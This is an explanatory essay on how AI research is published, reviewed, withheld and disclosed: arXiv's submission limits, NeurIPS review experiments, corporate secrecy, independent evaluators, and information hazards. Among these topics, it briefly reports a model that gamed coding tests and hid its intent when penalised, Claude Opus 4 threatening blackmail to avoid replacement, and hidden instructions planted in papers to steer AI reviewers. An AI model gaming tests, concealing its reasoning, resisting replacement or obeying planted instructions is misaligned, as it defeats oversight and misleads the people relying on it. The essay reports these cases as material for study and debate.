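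ETV Bharat also reported that authors returning from a ban may post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has accepted. Sigurðsson described a milder practice, in which arXiv asks this of some authors and typically stops after three such papers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. The ban also catches only carelessness, since an author who invents results and then proofreads the paper leaves no evidence of it.

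Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit only two papers a month to arXiv, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault that a small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers, which could leave other people's papers waiting for days or weeks.

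Avasthi, a biologist who campaigns for preprints, objects that the limit applies to everyone even though arXiv blames only a few submitters. The limit counts only the person who uploads a paper, so a business that mass-produces papers can rotate its submitters. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do the same. Rejected papers also count, so an author who submits an unusual paper risks half the month's allowance on one volunteer's judgment. Avasthi would prefer that software check whether a paper's statistics match its data, and that papers linking their claims to data and code get faster treatment. After the May announcement, ScienceAlert had also suggested that the solution might involve more AI.

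Sigurðsson had said in July that plenty of tools were available, but testing and deploying them took a lot of work, and they soon went out of date as AI improved and users adapted. Avasthi is probably right that determined abusers will get around the limit. The limit may still help if most of the excess submissions come from individuals who won't try to. But even if submissions fell back to the 2024 level, a moderator would spend about a minute on each paper.

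### What peer review adds

Many authors also submit their preprints to a conference for peer review. NeurIPS has twice tested how consistent the resulting decisions are.

In 2014 the conference's program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent 166 papers, about a tenth of the submissions, to two separate committees. Both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43, or 26%. Each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Committees that accepted the same numbers of papers at random would have disagreed on about 39%, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by a wide margin.

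Alina Beygelzimer and three colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, when NeurIPS had grown to more than five times its 2014 size. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers, and the organisers again estimated that about half of the accepted papers would change if they ran the process a second time. Decisions had not become noticeably more arbitrary as the conference grew, but the organisers' analysis suggested that they would if it accepted a smaller share of papers.

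Both experiments measured agreement between reviewers, which is different from correctness. Two reviewers can agree that a proof is sound and still disagree about whether it matters. In 2021, Cortes and Lawrence reanalysed the 2014 data and estimated that about half of the variation in quality scores was subjective. They found no correlation between the scores and later citations among accepted papers, but did find one among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

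In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues tested more directly whether medical reviewers find errors. They inserted nine major errors into each paper and sent the papers to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, or 29%, close to the 30% assumed in the earlier calculation about secret and open readers. At that rate, at least one of three independent reviewers would have a 64% chance of finding a given error. Machine learning reviewers may do better or worse, since they read different kinds of papers and face different deadlines.

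NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 1,678 papers for review in 2014 and 21,575 for its main track in 2025. *Paper Copilot* (Yang, 2025) compiled the confidence ratings that reviewers gave themselves at NeurIPS and at ICLR, another of the largest conferences. From 2022 to 2024, the averages stayed between 3.5 and 3.6 out of 5, slightly above the rating that NeurIPS reviewers can give themselves without carefully checking the mathematics.

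Outsiders can read some of these reviews. ICLR publishes reviews and discussions while they are under way, and NeurIPS does so after its decisions. ICML and CVPR, two other large conferences, keep theirs private. As Yang acknowledges, reviewers may be less candid when anyone can read their comments. But published reviews let readers see whether anyone questioned a particular experiment.

They also made it easier to see how many reviewers were using AI. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, analysed about 75,800 reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as fully AI-generated. The figure is only a rough guide, because detectors make mistakes and Pangram has an interest in finding such text.

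ICML 2026 produced stronger evidence that some reviewers use language models. Its organisers hid instructions in the files they sent to reviewers, telling any language model that read them to put particular phrases in the review. Some reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model submitted reviews containing those phrases, which a human is very unlikely to have chosen by chance. ICML rejected nearly 500 papers that these reviewers had themselves submitted.

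A machine-written review may well point out real mistakes. But authors can get one themselves before they submit, so a conference that passes it off as a specialist's opinion adds very little.

Reviewers also miss errors that anyone could find with a search. In January 2026 GPTZero, another detection company, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted by NeurIPS in 2025 and found at least 100 invented citations in around 50 of them, or only about 1%. NeurIPS responded, correctly, that an incorrect reference does not necessarily invalidate the research. But several reviewers had read each paper without noticing or objecting, and if they did not look up the references, they probably did not rerun the code. arXiv can now ban authors for a year for the same mistake.

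### Who looks at a paper after it is posted

Anyone can try to reproduce a public preprint, but few people do so systematically, because it is slow and brings little credit. Edward Raff, a machine learning researcher, reported in 2019 that he had tried to reimplement 255 papers without using their authors' code and had succeeded with 162, or 63.5%. A failure meant that a capable reader could not confirm the result from the text, though the paper could still be correct, since Raff may have misunderstood it or the authors may have left out a detail.

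Readers are quickest to check a paper when it makes a surprising claim and includes the material needed to test it. In June 2023 a preprint claimed that GPT-4, with the right prompts, could answer every question in a set drawn from mathematics and engineering courses at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Within days, three MIT students examined the data its authors had released and showed that some questions could not be answered from the information given, some prompts contained the answers, and GPT-4 had graded its own answers.

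Public attention is much less useful for checking a paper when readers can't see the data. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a paper on arXiv that claimed an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more new materials. Newspapers covered it and two prominent economists praised it. The data were private, so readers could only judge whether the claims were plausible. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts with the economists. In May MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from arXiv.

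Most preprints get neither kind of attention. Nobody has much reason to look for a mistake in a modest improvement on an obscure dataset. Papers from the best-funded laboratories can be difficult to check because few people can afford to repeat the training, even though many care about the result. Missing code or data discourages others who might have checked a paper.

Citations are weak evidence that anyone has checked a paper. Researchers cite papers to give credit, provide background or name a competing method, and they can do all of this after reading only the abstract. A working system that a later team builds on the result is better evidence, though it may work for other reasons.

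arXiv has no comment section under its papers. Readers who find unchecked AI text that the software missed can make a complaint under its code of conduct, according to CERN Courier. For scientific criticism they have to use social media, a blog or another paper, and a person who downloads the original from arXiv may never see it. ICLR lets the public comment next to the reviews, but this helps only with papers submitted there.

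AI reviewers can read papers that people ignore. In December 2025 Federico Bianchi and colleagues used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculated table entries, in papers that leading AI conferences and journals had published after peer review. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%). The checker found an average of 3.8 mistakes per paper at NeurIPS 2021 and 5.9 at NeurIPS 2025, most of them minor.

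The assumed average of 0.5 close readers per open paper would seem too low if every preprint got an AI reader like this on the day it appeared. But AI reviewers may share blind spots, especially when the author used the same model to write the paper. Dishonest authors can also manipulate them with hidden instructions, the same technique that helped ICML catch its reviewers. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 arXiv preprints with hidden text telling AI reviewers to give a favourable assessment.

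The imagined attack paper would probably be checked faster than most. The five developers would want to know at once whether the attack worked on their chatbots. If the team had released its code, both security researchers and fraudsters could test the attack in an afternoon.

### One peer-reviewed model and 722 manuscripts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, posted a preprint about its R1 model in January 2025 and released the model's weights at the same time. R1 learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers. Eight specialists reviewed the paper for *Nature*, which published a revised version in September 2025 along with their reports and DeepSeek's replies. *Nature* described R1 as the first major language model to go through peer review. AI companies were publishing little at the time about how they built their leading models.

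The reviewers asked for more information about the training data and safety tests, and questioned whether R1 had learned from the output of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek added technical details and a fuller safety evaluation, and cut back on descriptions of the model in human terms. It said that it had not deliberately trained R1 on OpenAI's output, but that the web pages used to train the underlying model might have included some.

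This was a real improvement on the preprint, but the reviewers still had to trust the company's account of its data, and they did not train the model again. Other laboratories had by then tried the published method on their own models with some success, which was probably better evidence that it worked than any referee's report. The questions about safety came too late to affect the release, because the weights had been available to download for eight months before the *Nature* paper appeared.

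OpenAI released its 722 mathematical manuscripts without journal review, and it did not need arXiv to release them. Under arXiv's new submission limit, one person would take 30 years to submit them all.

Software can verify about 300 of the results, and it checks them more strictly than any referee would. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the problem the mathematicians had in mind, and that the formal proof is the one in the manuscript. The mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes papers showed why the second check is needed.

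The other 420 or so need human readers. If specialists spent a working week on each, checking them all would take about eight years of work, and most mathematicians could judge only the few in their own field. Readers will presumably start with the famous problems, so an error in a minor result could last much longer.

A written proof contains everything a reader needs to judge it, even if OpenAI never names the model or publishes the prompts. A claim about how a company trained a language model, like those in the R1 paper, depends on data and computer runs that only the company has seen. Even eight referees cannot make up for that lack of access. Most AI preprints report experiments, so they are more like the R1 paper than a proof.

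### What a preprint has passed on its first day

When an ordinary AI preprint appears, usually only its authors and perhaps a few colleagues have checked whether it is correct. A moderator has spent about a minute checking its topic and form. If the person who uploaded it was new to the section, an endorser may also have glanced at it.

Neither the endorser nor the moderator had to consider whether someone could use the paper to cause harm. The authors may have thought about it, or their university or company may have asked them to, but arXiv doesn't require evidence of this.

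The authors needed the legal right to license the work to arXiv, though a moderator could not verify that in a minute. If they work for a company or a government laboratory, their employer may well have read the paper for secrets before they uploaded it. For those authors, that check is the one most likely to have happened, because a leak would harm the employer.

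## Why machine learning publishes openly, and what companies now keep back

Most machine learning researchers post a paper straight away, without waiting for someone to check it, partly because people in their field consider sharing a duty.

### From common property to free journals

The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of that duty in a 1942 essay on the values of science. He argued that scientists can claim credit for a discovery but that the discovery belongs to everyone, so they ought to publish it. He wrote that "secrecy is the antithesis of this norm", and noted that the norm clashes with an economy that treats technology as private property. Publishing a claim lets other people test it but doesn't ensure that they will. Merton listed organised scepticism, the habit of testing claims before accepting them, as a separate value.

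Merton was describing an ideal. In 1974 Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who studied the Apollo moon rocks, and many of them thought some secrecy was reasonable, such as to stop a rival from taking an unfinished result.

The ideal of open publication led machine learning researchers into fights with publishers. In 2001, forty editors of the journal *Machine Learning* resigned because its publisher, Kluwer, restricted access to subscribers. They backed the new *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which put every paper online for free. In 2018, Thomas Dietterich, who now chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, organised a boycott of *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a planned subscription journal. More than 3,000 researchers pledged not to submit papers to it, review for it or edit it. The journal still launched in January 2019.

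Both protests were about who could afford to read a paper. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* uses referees, just as Kluwer's journal did, so the editors who left were not objecting to review before publication. A free journal could screen its papers for hazards without breaking any principle those editors had defended. Posting papers before review is a separate habit, which machine learning adopted from physics along with arXiv.

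Researchers in the field also share data and code, partly because they compare methods by running them on the same test sets. The University of California, Irvine, has hosted a public collection of datasets since 1987. Sharing code became common later. In 2019 NeurIPS began to expect code with accepted papers, and about three quarters of them included it, up from less than half in 2018.

### Which benefits need a reader

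Supporters of openness say that it exposes errors, speeds up research, gives more people access and lets outsiders hold powerful institutions to account. Access immediately helps a student whose university can't afford journals, even if nobody has checked the paper. Research speeds up only if somebody uses the result, and a team that builds on a wrong result may lose months before it finds out why its own system doesn't work.

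Someone has to read a paper closely to find its errors, and most preprints never get such a reader. To hold a company accountable, the reader must also be competent, independent of the company and able to see enough of the data to contradict it. A company that publishes a paper but withholds the data can fairly say it has shared its research, yet outsiders still can't test the claims that matter to them.

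Authors benefit from publishing even if nobody reads them closely. A dated preprint shows who had an idea first, and a list of papers helps its author get a job. Companies have therefore recruited researchers by letting them publish. When OpenAI started in December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish. A few weeks later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever emailed colleagues that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly medium term, but that it would be fine not to share the science later. OpenAI published the email in 2024 during a dispute with Elon Musk. If other companies thought the same way, they were open partly in order to hire, and could stop once they could attract people with money and computing power instead.

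### What researchers said they wanted

Machine learning researchers have also said in a survey what they think people should share. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the questionnaire in September and October 2019. The people who replied were more likely to work at universities than those who did not, and their work was cited less on average.

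The survey asked whether machine learning research institutions, "including firms, governments, and universities", should practise pre-publication review. Respondents were to consider the burden of review, including researchers' time. Of those who answered, 59% agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). People who knew more about AI safety were more likely to agree.

That result is easy to overstate, because the questionnaire defined pre-publication review quite narrowly. An institution would need a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publishing work that had some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion would have to include the lead and senior authors, last at least an hour, and be capable of changing a decision, such as whether to publish part of the work. The imagined team with the chatbot attack could meet all of these conditions without involving anyone else.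 The 59% therefore supported a serious discussion, and the survey did not cover whether an outside panel should be able to stop a paper.

Zhang and colleagues also showed each respondent three items from a list of seven and asked how openly researchers should share them. Of those asked, 84% said researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, but only 22% said the same about the trained model. Respondents felt nearly as strongly about results and detailed methods as about the high-level description, but thought researchers should be encouraged, not required, to share code and training data. Academic and industry researchers did not differ significantly.

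Respondents were most willing to let researchers withhold the items that make misuse easiest. The survey took place three years before ChatGPT, so opinions may have changed.

### What companies stopped publishing

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 model in 2019 but explained how it worked. In March 2023 it released GPT-4 with a long technical report that left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware and computing power used to train it, the training data and the training method. OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give more details to third parties who could advise it on weighing those concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

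Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was still a more important reason than safety, though he expected that to change. This was unusually candid, and the report had not made clear which reason mattered more. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in the past, because AI would become extremely powerful.

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, in 2017, and competitors built their businesses on it. Xu (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, quotes the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, who calls that paper a classic cautionary tale because Google patented parts of the technology but nobody paid for it. Nur Ahmed, also quoted there, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where a patent can protect a published discovery, whereas AI companies usually gain little from disclosing a technical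 advance.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that its researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper that the changes were meant to protect the company's lead, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the new process spared researchers from spending time on papers the company would never approve, and that DeepMind still published hundreds of papers a year.

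A six-month embargo is long in this field, but it is much milder than leaving the details out for good. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs an AI start-up, told The Next Web she doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its program for predicting protein shapes, as readily as it once did.

Stanford University's 2026 *AI Index* found that the most advanced models were now the least transparent and that their developers disclosed little about how they trained them, A News reported. In July 2026 Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted a preprint on 317 AI start-ups that had been valued at more than $1 billion at some point between 1998 and 2025. For 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, they found no papers or preprints in which someone from the company had played a leading role, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published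 zero research papers*. Together, the 317 companies led only 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published in 2025, about one in a thousand.

Even the companies that did publish relied on a few people. Sixteen of them produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. Eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more qualifying papers. A company's valuation had practically no correlation (0.017) with the number of papers it had led, which suggests that investors don't reward publication.

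The study's main weakness is that it did not count blog posts and technical reports. Avijit Ghosh of the AI company Hugging Face says in Xu's article that many AI companies now announce results that way, often with code or data. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) show how much a count of formal papers can miss. They found no papers from Anthropic in OpenAlex, a large public index of research, so they collected Anthropic's and OpenAI's work from the companies' own websites. Both companies were among the most cited publishers of AI safety research.

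The 52.4% is also poor evidence that companies are publishing less than they used to, since a company that has never published can't have cut back. Many of the 317 probably sell products built on other people's methods and do little research. The study leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft, which publish a great deal, because they are not start-ups. The study does show that a company can reach a very high valuation without describing its technology in a paper that outsiders can test. Ioannidis made the same complaint about Theranos, a blood-testing company that turned out to be a fraud.

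Ghosh thinks where a company publishes matters less than whether it releases enough code, data or model weights for others to verify its claims. Some Chinese companies do well by that standard. Grasso (2026) reports in *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* that Chinese start-ups in the study published more steadily than American ones, and that Moonshot AI had recently released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. But weights alone don't show how a company trained its model or what data it used.

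### Telling profit, reputation and safety apart

A company may withhold research because competitors would use it, it would embarrass the company, or it could help someone do harm. All three reasons can apply to the same paper. For example, if a company's model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the training method would be useful to both competitors and attackers, and the test results may also embarrass the company by showing that the model attacked something it was told to leave alone.

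Reports about DeepMind show how hard it is to judge a company's publication decisions from outside. One current employee told the Financial Times that DeepMind had stopped a paper showing that its Gemini model was less capable or less safe than its rivals. The employee said it had also blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might seem hostile. A person close to DeepMind replied that the company does not block papers about security weaknesses and publishes them after giving the affected company time to fix the problem.

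If the employee's account is right, the blocked ChatGPT paper sounds a lot like the imagined team's. An outsider who heard only that the company had held back a paper about attacks on chatbots would naturally assume the company was worried about misuse.

In 2020, Google managers told Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and that the authors had submitted it for internal review too late. Gebru's supporters thought Google was protecting a technology that mattered to its business. Gebru lost her job in the dispute. Google said she had resigned, and she said she had been fired. The paper passed peer review at an academic conference and was published in March 2021, so anyone could judge whether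 Dean's criticisms justified withholding it.

When a paper stays secret, outsiders have to infer the company's reason from patterns, such as how long it holds the paper. A fixed delay of six months for "strategic" work looks commercial, because a trade secret loses value as competitors catch up, while a dangerous method doesn't become safe after a set time. A delay does make sense for safety if engineers need the time to repair a particular weakness.

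Another clue to a company's motives is who may see the work while it is withheld from the public. A company worried only about misuse has little reason to hide it from a vetted specialist who promises confidentiality. If it refuses specialists who might one day work for a competitor, it is probably protecting its business as well.

*Nature* published DeepMind's paper on AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 without the code, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind wanted to protect the drug-discovery business of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, while *Nature* named biosecurity as one reason it might allow authors to withhold code. In November DeepMind released the code and let academics apply for the weights for non-commercial use. Those terms keep out rival drug companies and would also make misuse a little harder, so they are consistent with both a commercial and a biosecurity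 motive.

The influence of reputation on what companies publish is easiest to detect across many papers, because a company protecting its image will publish flattering results and keep back the others. Strauss and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in 9,439 papers on generative AI, published between January 2020 and March 2025 by five large companies and six American universities. The companies' safety research was mostly about training models to behave as intended and testing them before release. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with topics such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or false answers, where research might harm sales or bring lawsuits.

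*Real-World Gaps* argues that companies have economic and reputational reasons to play such problems down. But the same figure for the universities was only 6%, and they have no product to protect. The universities may lack the data, since only the companies can see how millions of people use their systems. Outsiders also see only the papers that a company released. To tell bias from lack of interest, someone would need a list of the papers it stopped, with the reasons recorded at the time.

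### Who checks work that stays inside

Inside a company, the authors' colleagues are the first to check a result. They can inspect the code, the data and the failed runs, which NeurIPS reviewers cannot, and they may notice a mistake quickly if a product depends on the result. But they often share the authors' blind spots, and they may hesitate to point out what Kantrowitz calls a "cherished error" to the manager who made it.

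A competitor has the skill to check a company's work and no reason to go easy on it. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the findings, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards so the other could test the underlying model. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, sometimes behaved in worrying ways, especially when a tester tried to misuse them. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. The arrangement resembled the one between Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore but was narrower, because the companies tested finished models and did not share their unpublished research.

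Independent evaluators can sometimes see more. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and within days OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". Yet two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish. One person said Anthropic's position towards some evaluators seemed to have changed by 8 October. Anthropic said the claim did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve whole reports.

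The companies say they worry that an evaluator could carry trade secrets to a competitor. One proposal would have employees watch the evaluators at work, and another would bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once. The second would protect secrets, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and leave fewer people able to compare the companies.

Evaluators also need time, and they need to notice what a company has not shown them. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

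More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, have signed a letter asking that evaluators control their own findings, have broad access and be protected from retaliation. Staff who talk to evaluators may need protection too. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information.

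Even fully independent evaluators would face a technical problem. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations outside the test. An evaluator can truthfully report that a model behaved well in every trial, but the model may still behave badly with real users.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models before release. As a civilian agency, it could share its results with the public, as it did in September 2025 when it published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones.

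In June 2026, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order. This account comes from unnamed people quoted in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Some officials saw the move as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more say over model testing. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was cooperating, but gave no reason for the halt. OpenAI had lobbied to keep CAISI strong.

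A month earlier the Commerce Department had removed from its website the details of agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). By November CAISI had a new name and no permanent leader, and had still not resumed publishing, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Members of Congress had been asking why since August. A non-profit also sued for key documents about the administration's voluntary testing framework, but the administration declined to hand them over, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

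The government may have a good reason for some of this. A report that explains which attacks a model can carry out could help an attacker, and a hazard check might well remove those pages. But a complete halt also covers harmless findings, such as how two models compare on a standard test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports list several weaknesses found by CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. The public can therefore learn something about the results even when a government tests models in private.

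CAISI still tests models, so its checks may be as good as before, but nobody outside government can now tell. No law requires the companies or the rest of the government to act on CAISI's findings, and publicity was one of the few ways it could put pressure on them.

### Safety research that nobody else sees

Companies keep some of their research on making AI safer to themselves. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, wrote that most of its safety work goes unpublished and that the company should do more to publish it. Such work often goes unpublished because writing a paper takes weeks, many results are small, and the people who could write them up are needed on the next model.

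When companies keep results back, others may repeat the same mistakes. In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment on a model that cheated at programming tasks, for example by making a test pass without solving the problem. The model worked through each task in writing first, and often wrote that it meant to cheat. OpenAI's researchers tried an obvious remedy, which was to penalise the model in training whenever it wrote this. It learned to leave its intention out of the text and continued to cheat.

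Suppose five companies were considering that remedy and each would need three months to discover that it fails. If the first to find out publishes, the other four save a year of work between them. Publication probably helps more by preventing a mistaken release. Without it, a company that penalises the text and sees no more talk of cheating may conclude that the remedy worked and release a model that has learned to hide what it is doing.

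A developer can harm its reputation by publishing bad news about its own model, though. In May 2025 Anthropic described a test in which Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, threatened to expose an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Much of the press coverage treated this as a fault specific to Claude. A month later Anthropic ran similar tests on 16 models from several developers and found many did the same. A developer that hadn't run the test, or hadn't published the result, would have avoided the first round of headlines.

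Safety methods can also make models more useful, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep them secret and makes cautious researchers hesitate to publish them. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train models on human judgments of their answers, which they had developed partly to make AI follow people's intentions. The method later helped make ChatGPT successful and intensified competition between AI companies. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist quoted by Xu, thinks that AI research can speed up the development of harmful models whether companies publish it or keep it secret.

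Companies can share sensitive findings with each other without publishing them. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, announced an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities. If the agreement works as intended, one member can warn the others about a fix that failed without alerting attackers. University researchers and companies outside the group don't get the warning, so they can't check whether the finding behind it is correct.

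## When to withhold a sensitive result, and who should decide

When members of the Frontier Model Forum warn each other privately about a weakness, they judge that other developers need the information more urgently than the public does. The imagined team with the chatbot attack faces a similar choice with less help. It could publish everything, withhold the code, warn the five developers first or tell nobody. To choose well, it has to estimate who would gain from each option and consider whether it should decide alone.

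### How true information can cause harm

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary for this problem. His *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Because the definition covers only true information, checking whether a result is hazardous involves checking whether it is correct. Keeping a paper secret protects nobody if the attack it describes doesn't work.

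Bostrom listed many types of hazard, and three matter most for research papers. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all a skilled reader needs to cause harm. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards something that is already public. In the imagined paper, the working requests are a data hazard, and the idea that a program can write such requests is an idea hazard. If a popular blog later announced that this attack worked best against banks, it would create an attention hazard even though the paper was already out.

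Withholding code addresses only the data hazard, the risk that specific details will help someone do harm. Sometimes the most useful thing an adversary can learn is that a project is possible at all, as every government learned about the atomic bomb in August 1945. Publication can also direct an attacker's attention, which matters because he has to search for a good way to do harm among countless options. A safety team that publishes a careful ranking of the worst weaknesses in AI systems does some of that search for him, and a more accurate ranking helps him more.

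Attention hazards weaken the common defence that a result is already public. They are also hard to act on, because a clumsy attempt to suppress something draws attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A conference might well have the same effect if it publicly rejected the chatbot paper on security grounds weeks after the preprint appeared.

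Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard was often to carry on as if it did not exist, because ignorance has its own dangers, which are often greater. Researchers can also reduce a hazard without secrecy by putting less effort into a line of work. Bostrom repeated Kantrowitz's warning that insiders gain power from secrets, and noted that restrictions on information have often served special interests. Calling a result an information hazard therefore identifies a possible harm but doesn't settle whether to publish.

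### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, proposed weighing that harm by asking whether publishing a result would help people who want to misuse it more than it would help people trying to stop them. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the ordinary benefits of science, such as economic growth, so a paper that fails their test may still be worth publishing.

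Publication does less damage if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or hearing about it from each other. Shevlane and Dafoe exclude another argument that authors often make, that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They suggest that authors ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, and if everyone relied on this excuse, the field would never hold anything back.

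Attackers must also be able to use what they learn. They may not read scientific papers or understand them, and even a paper they understand may be useless without expensive equipment and experienced staff. Knowledge meant for defence can also help attackers. Spammers, for example, can learn what to avoid from the published design of a spam filter.

A paper therefore makes the most difference to attackers who can apply the result but could not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the Goldilocks zone, and it shifts with what the authors release. A new idea helps strong groups that had nearly reached it, while code and weights help weaker ones. An intelligence agency might learn nothing from the chatbot paper, but its code would greatly help a small gang of fraudsters, so a reviewer who considers only the most capable attacker will underestimate the harm.

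The same questions apply to defenders, who may already know about the problem or be unable to use the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe add several that concern only defence:

- How many more people will work on a solution once they know?
- Does a good solution exist, or is the weakness part of how the system works?
- Can one organisation put the solution in place for everyone, or must millions of people act?

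Most of these considerations favor publishing an ordinary software flaw. Such flaws are common and fairly easy to find, so attackers may already know about a given one. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically.

Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in locks. In many offices and apartment buildings, each ordinary key opens one door and a master key opens them all. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a method for working out the master key from a single ordinary key and its lock. He saw no simple and fully effective remedy short of giving up master keys, which would have required each building to replace its locks by hand. Locksmiths, whose trade kept such flaws quiet, called Blaze irresponsible, but researchers in his field of computer security expect to publish them.

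Some assumed numbers show why the two cases differ. Suppose attackers who had the paper and met no resistance could do 100 units of harm. Without the paper they could do 30, because some of them already know the trick. Defenders who learn of the problem can prevent 90% of the harm if it is a software flaw, but only 20% if it is the lock weakness. For simplicity, defenders who don't know about the problem prevent nothing.

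For the software flaw, silence leads to 30 units of harm and publication to 10. For the locks, silence leads to 30 and publication to 80. Publication does less harm than silence when the share of harm attackers could do anyway plus the share defenders could prevent exceeds 100%. The political scientists Jacob Shapiro and David Siegel, whose work Shevlane and Dafoe discuss, identified much the same two factors when they studied whether governments should publish weaknesses that terrorists might exploit.

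A private warning to defenders does better than either option. If it reached every defender and never leaked, it would leave 3 units of harm from the software flaw and 24 from the locks. Software researchers therefore usually warn the maker first and publish once a patch is ready.

### Why habits from software may not suit AI

AI researchers borrowed the practice of "responsible disclosure", and the term, from computer security. OpenAI called its delayed release of GPT-2 an experiment in responsible disclosure, and its critics used arguments from the same field to say that it should have released the model sooner. Shevlane and Dafoe think both sides relied too much on the comparison, because the software practice depends on somebody being able to write a patch.

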